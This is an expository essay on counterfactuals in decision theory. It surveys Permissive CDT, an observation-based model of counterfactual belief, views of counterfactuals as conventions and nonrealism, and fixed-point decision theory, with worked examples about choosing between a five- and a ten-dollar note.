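In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares the problem to the invention of probability theory. Two people can disagree about how likely rain is and still agree that each person's credences in rain and no rain should add up to 1. He suggests that anyone looking for the laws of probability would have gone wrong by first asking which credences were objectively correct in each situation. On his analogy, theorists should stop looking for the correct counterfactuals and ask what makes an agent's counterfactual beliefs coherent. He came to this view through Sam Eisenstat, who discovered the Troll Bridge problem.

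The weakest version, which Demski calls Permissive CDT, has one basic axiom:

(a □→ o) and a together imply o

If an agent does a, and o would happen if it did a, then o happens. An agent can therefore refute a false conditional about a by doing a. This constrains the agent's beliefs only by requiring them to be correct about the action it chooses, and the agent that takes the five already meets that requirement.

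Permissive CDT doesn't force agents to explore, because an agent that tried everything would eventually press a button that destroys the world. It does allow them to experiment when they expect the information to be worth the cost. Suppose the agent will face the same two notes N times, and has credence c that the ten is genuine and 1 − c that it is worthless. If it tries the ten first and then takes whichever note has proved better, it gains 5 dollars in every round if the ten is genuine and loses 5 dollars once if it is not. It should therefore try the ten if

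5N · c > 5 · (1 − c)

that is, if c is above 1 / (N + 1). With 99 rounds ahead, any credence above 1% is enough. But an agent that is certain the ten is worthless never tries it, and neither does one that gives enough credence to a disaster.

Demski rejects Permissive CDT because of his Dutch book argument. Eisenstat favoured something like the permissive version for some time before he accepted the argument.

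The comparison with probability is also weak because evidence may not resolve disagreements about alternatives. People who start with different credences about how a coin is weighted will usually come to agree after watching enough tosses, but two agents that disagree about an action neither of them takes may never see anything that bears on their disagreement. Demski expects that an agent following Permissive CDT could not use experiments to separate the rival hypotheses in problems like Newcomb's, and would have to choose between them by how plausible they seemed. If so, the agent's initial opinion determines what it does in these problems, no matter how long it operates.

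### What past observations can rule out

Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson's model gives observation a larger role, including observation of other people. A hypothesis in the model is any set of complete histories of the world, and the agent gives each hypothesis a weight. Each observation eliminates the hypotheses it contradicts. Suppose that h is the history the agent has observed and h′ is a different one, in which it acted otherwise. The support for outcome y at h′ is then

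Σ φ(A), summed over every hypothesis A that is compatible with h, is compatible with h′, and implies y at h′

where φ(A) is the weight of A. A hypothesis that has survived what actually happened can in this way support a belief about what did not.

For example, an agent takes the five and then sees a stranger pick up a ten and spend it. Suppose it began with three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis about ten-dollar notes | Weight | After the stranger spends one |
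|---|---|---|
| Good for whoever takes them | 3 | survives |
| Worthless for whoever takes them | 6 | eliminated |
| Good for everyone except this agent | 1 | survives |

If we turn the weights into probabilities, the agent at first thinks that taking the ten would have brought it 3 dollars on average. After watching the stranger, it corrects this estimate to 7.50 dollars without ever having taken the ten itself, so it takes the ten next time.

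Di Tillio and colleagues use the model to explain why some counterfactual questions are easier to answer than others. If we ask what would have happened had someone put her hand in a fire, many past cases support the same answer. If we ask what would have happened without gravity, no observation has ever tested a hypothesis about such a world, so the weights on these hypotheses are as arbitrary as they were at the start. The question of what would have happened if the American government had rescued Lehman Brothers in 2008 falls in between, because earlier rescues and crises support conflicting answers. Counterfactual beliefs can also change after the event. If a student studies for an exam and fails, we become more confident that he would have failed without studying.

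The agent's choice in this model still depends heavily on the initial weights. The agent can never eliminate the third hypothesis in the table by watching strangers. If that hypothesis had a weight of 4 instead of 1, the agent would expect about 4.29 dollars from taking the ten and would go on taking the five. Di Tillio and colleagues acknowledge that most models of rational agents don't explain where such weights come from.

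An agent that gives weight only to single complete histories, as a strict Bayesian does in this model, has no counterfactual beliefs. Once it takes the five, it has ruled out every history in which it took the ten.

Di Tillio and colleagues also prove that an agent able to consider every hypothesis from the start gains nothing by adding counterfactual conclusions to its data. Suppose every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out implies that it would have got ten dollars by taking the ten. Recording "I would have got ten dollars" as an observation eliminates none of these hypotheses, so its predictions stay the same. People can't consider everything at once, so they may still benefit when an imagined case brings a neglected hypothesis to mind. But they may also fill in the imagined case to suit what they already think, as Di Tillio and colleagues suspect people do in politics.

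This makes counterfactual beliefs dispensable only after the choice. Before choosing, the agent has to predict what would follow from each option, and the weights determine those predictions.

### Counterfactuals as a convention of communication

Caspar Oesterheld, who helped devise the sale of two boxes and the auction of hypotheses, thinks that agents need not base their choices on ordinary counterfactuals. In a comment on Leong's post, he compares the meaning of "What would have happened if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy?" to the meaning of the word "chair". It isn't clear exactly what we should imagine happening instead (perhaps the laws of physics briefly failed inside Oswald's gun), but English speakers share a rough convention for understanding the question, which is enough for them to communicate. Someone who says "if it hadn't suddenly started to rain, I would have been on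 time" tells us about the actual morning, for example that she didn't just lose track of time. Some of these conventions convey information better than others, but Oesterheld doubts that we could identify a single best one.

Oesterheld is willing to follow the usual conventions when he talks about Kennedy, but he bases his choices on conditional expectations, as EDT recommends, much as a person can use the word "chair" normally and never sit on chairs. He distinguishes the two. If he learned that Kennedy had survived, he would conclude that the history books were wrong, but that doesn't answer the question about Oswald. On his view, "if the agent had taken the ten, it would have had ten dollars" may be a good way to tell someone that the note is genuine, but it gives the agent no further reason to take the ten.

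Leong agrees with much of this but thinks the different uses of counterfactuals are closely related, because they probably grow out of the same intuitions. Another commenter argues that predictions and counterfactuals share a mechanism. A model can compute what would follow from an input without information about whether that input will occur. If people use one mechanism for both, a mistake about what would have happened in the past is likely to recur in later decisions.

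Fernandes partly supports Oesterheld in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*. She distinguishes the counterfactuals we use when we control something from those we use to reason about evidence, and argues that accounts like Lewis's run into trouble because they use one relation for both purposes. But her view still gives counterfactuals a role in control, which Oesterheld denies they have.

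His view also doesn't remove the freedom to choose beliefs, because EDT still needs a conditional expectation for actions the agent is certain it won't take.

### No fact about the other action

Jessica Taylor has described a more radical position, which she calls counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently; there are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. While choosing, the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each action given what it knows, and pick the action with the best guaranteed result. It never has to imagine a fixed program giving an output that the program cannot give.

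This view, however, makes it hard to call anyone's choice a mistake. Suppose a robot takes five dollars when it could have taken ten, and an observer who has run its program already knows it will. For the observer, "if the robot takes the ten, it gets ten dollars" and "if the robot takes the ten, it gets nothing" are both true, because the robot doesn't take the ten. Taylor sees this relativism as the view's main problem, since agents with different knowledge will judge the same action differently. An agent that becomes certain of its own action too early also faces the problem of self-fulfilling proofs. Demski thinks nonrealism resembles his subjective theory but adds a separate idea he rejects, that an agent should reason about an action exactly as it would about new information.

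Taylor came to prefer an alternative on which an agent's source code depends on its policy. Suppose the robot reads its program, A, and takes the five. Later it runs A and confirms that A takes the five in that situation. On Taylor's view, if the robot had taken the ten, it would have had a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked. This imagined case contains no contradiction. The self-fulfilling proof no longer applies to it either, because the proof depends on the robot running A, and a robot that took the ten would not be running A. But for the robot to have had a different program, its programmers must have written something else, and whatever led them to write it must have been different too.

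Demski worries about how far these differences spread. Suppose a robot has taken the ten a thousand times and received ten dollars each time. To evaluate the five, it has to imagine having a program that would take the five even after all that experience. The most likely world containing such a program might be a strange one in which the five is worth a hundred dollars, and the robot would then take the five. Taylor replies that the usual approach is stranger, since we have to imagine that a program built to get the most money would get it by taking the smaller note. It is easier to imagine that the robot was never purely trying to get the most money. We could also limit the differences by supposing a program identical to A except for this one choice. Taylor warns that an environment like Troll Bridge could punish a program that has such an exception, and she doesn't claim to have a finished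 theory.

### Beliefs that come true because someone holds them

A musician may play better at an audition if she is confident. Some people conclude that truth doesn't determine what she should believe about her chances, and that she may as well choose the belief that helps her most.

*Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* argues against this, using the belief "I will go to the beach this evening". The belief is true if the speaker goes and false if he doesn't, just as "it will rain this evening" is true if it rains. His actions are as much a part of reality as the weather. Normally he believes he will go because he has decided to go, so the belief doesn't bring about its own truth. It can also turn out false, since a tsunami may wash the beach away, he may catch a cold, or he may find in the evening that he never wanted to go. One commenter adds that a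 decision differs from a belief about that decision, and that agents who decide because of such beliefs run into the traps that Löb's theorem creates.

These points show that beliefs about one's own actions can be true or false. They don't settle which belief to adopt when each of several would be true if one held it, and the post's author says in the discussion that he makes no claims about that case. Demski's *FixDT* does address it. The name stands for fixed-point decision theory, and the agent in it follows two rules:

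1. Its credences must be accurate once it holds them. If f(p) is the probability of an event when the agent has credence p in it, the agent must choose a p with f(p) = p.
2. Among the credences that pass this test, it chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the musician's chance of success is 20% if her credence in success is 0.4 or less and 80% if it is 0.6 or more, and that the chance rises steadily in between.

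| Her credence in success | Her chance of success | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | no |

The first rule allows three credences, and the second selects 0.80. Going up to 0.95 would make her wrong without improving her chances.

A credence above the accurate one could sometimes bring better results, and then the two rules conflict with the advice to believe whatever helps. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs frighten customers, so that there are always about 5% more runs than it predicts. If it forecasts 100, there are 105, and if it raises its forecast to 105, there are about 110. Its executives could order reporters to cut each honest forecast by 10%. Cutting a forecast of 105 to 94.5 would lead to about 99 runs instead of 110. But the forecast would still be wrong, and viewers who learned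 of the policy could work out the original figure.

The musician may not be making an epistemic error when she chooses 0.80 because of its results. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, holds that reasons for thinking something good can also be genuine epistemic reasons for believing it true. Her case supports this view to some extent, because both 0.20 and 0.80 would be accurate if she held them, and her preference for success only decides between them. Someone may object that if she starts at 0.20, her present evidence supports 0.20 and she has to go beyond it to reach 0.80. But if she knows how her confidence affects her playing, her evidence also supports the claim that 0.80 would be accurate if she held it.

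It is hard to see how she could learn this. If she stays at 0.20, she succeeds in one audition out of five, as she expects. She would get the same results if her chance were 20% whatever she believed, so they never count against that hypothesis. Demski finds that this problem affects learning in his theory generally. The agent may settle on a bad credence and get no evidence about the better one. It can learn some accurate credences, such as 0.20 and 0.80, because small errors around them correct themselves. But small errors around 0.50 grow. At a credence of 0.51 her chance is already 0.53, so experience drives her further from 0.50.

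Demski also considers replacing actions with such beliefs. If a robot's probability of taking the ten always equals the probability q it assigns to taking it, then every q is accurate. A robot that knows both notes are genuine expects 5 + 5q dollars and chooses q = 1. One that thinks the ten is worthless expects 5 · (1 − q) dollars and chooses q = 0, so it always takes the five, as it predicted.
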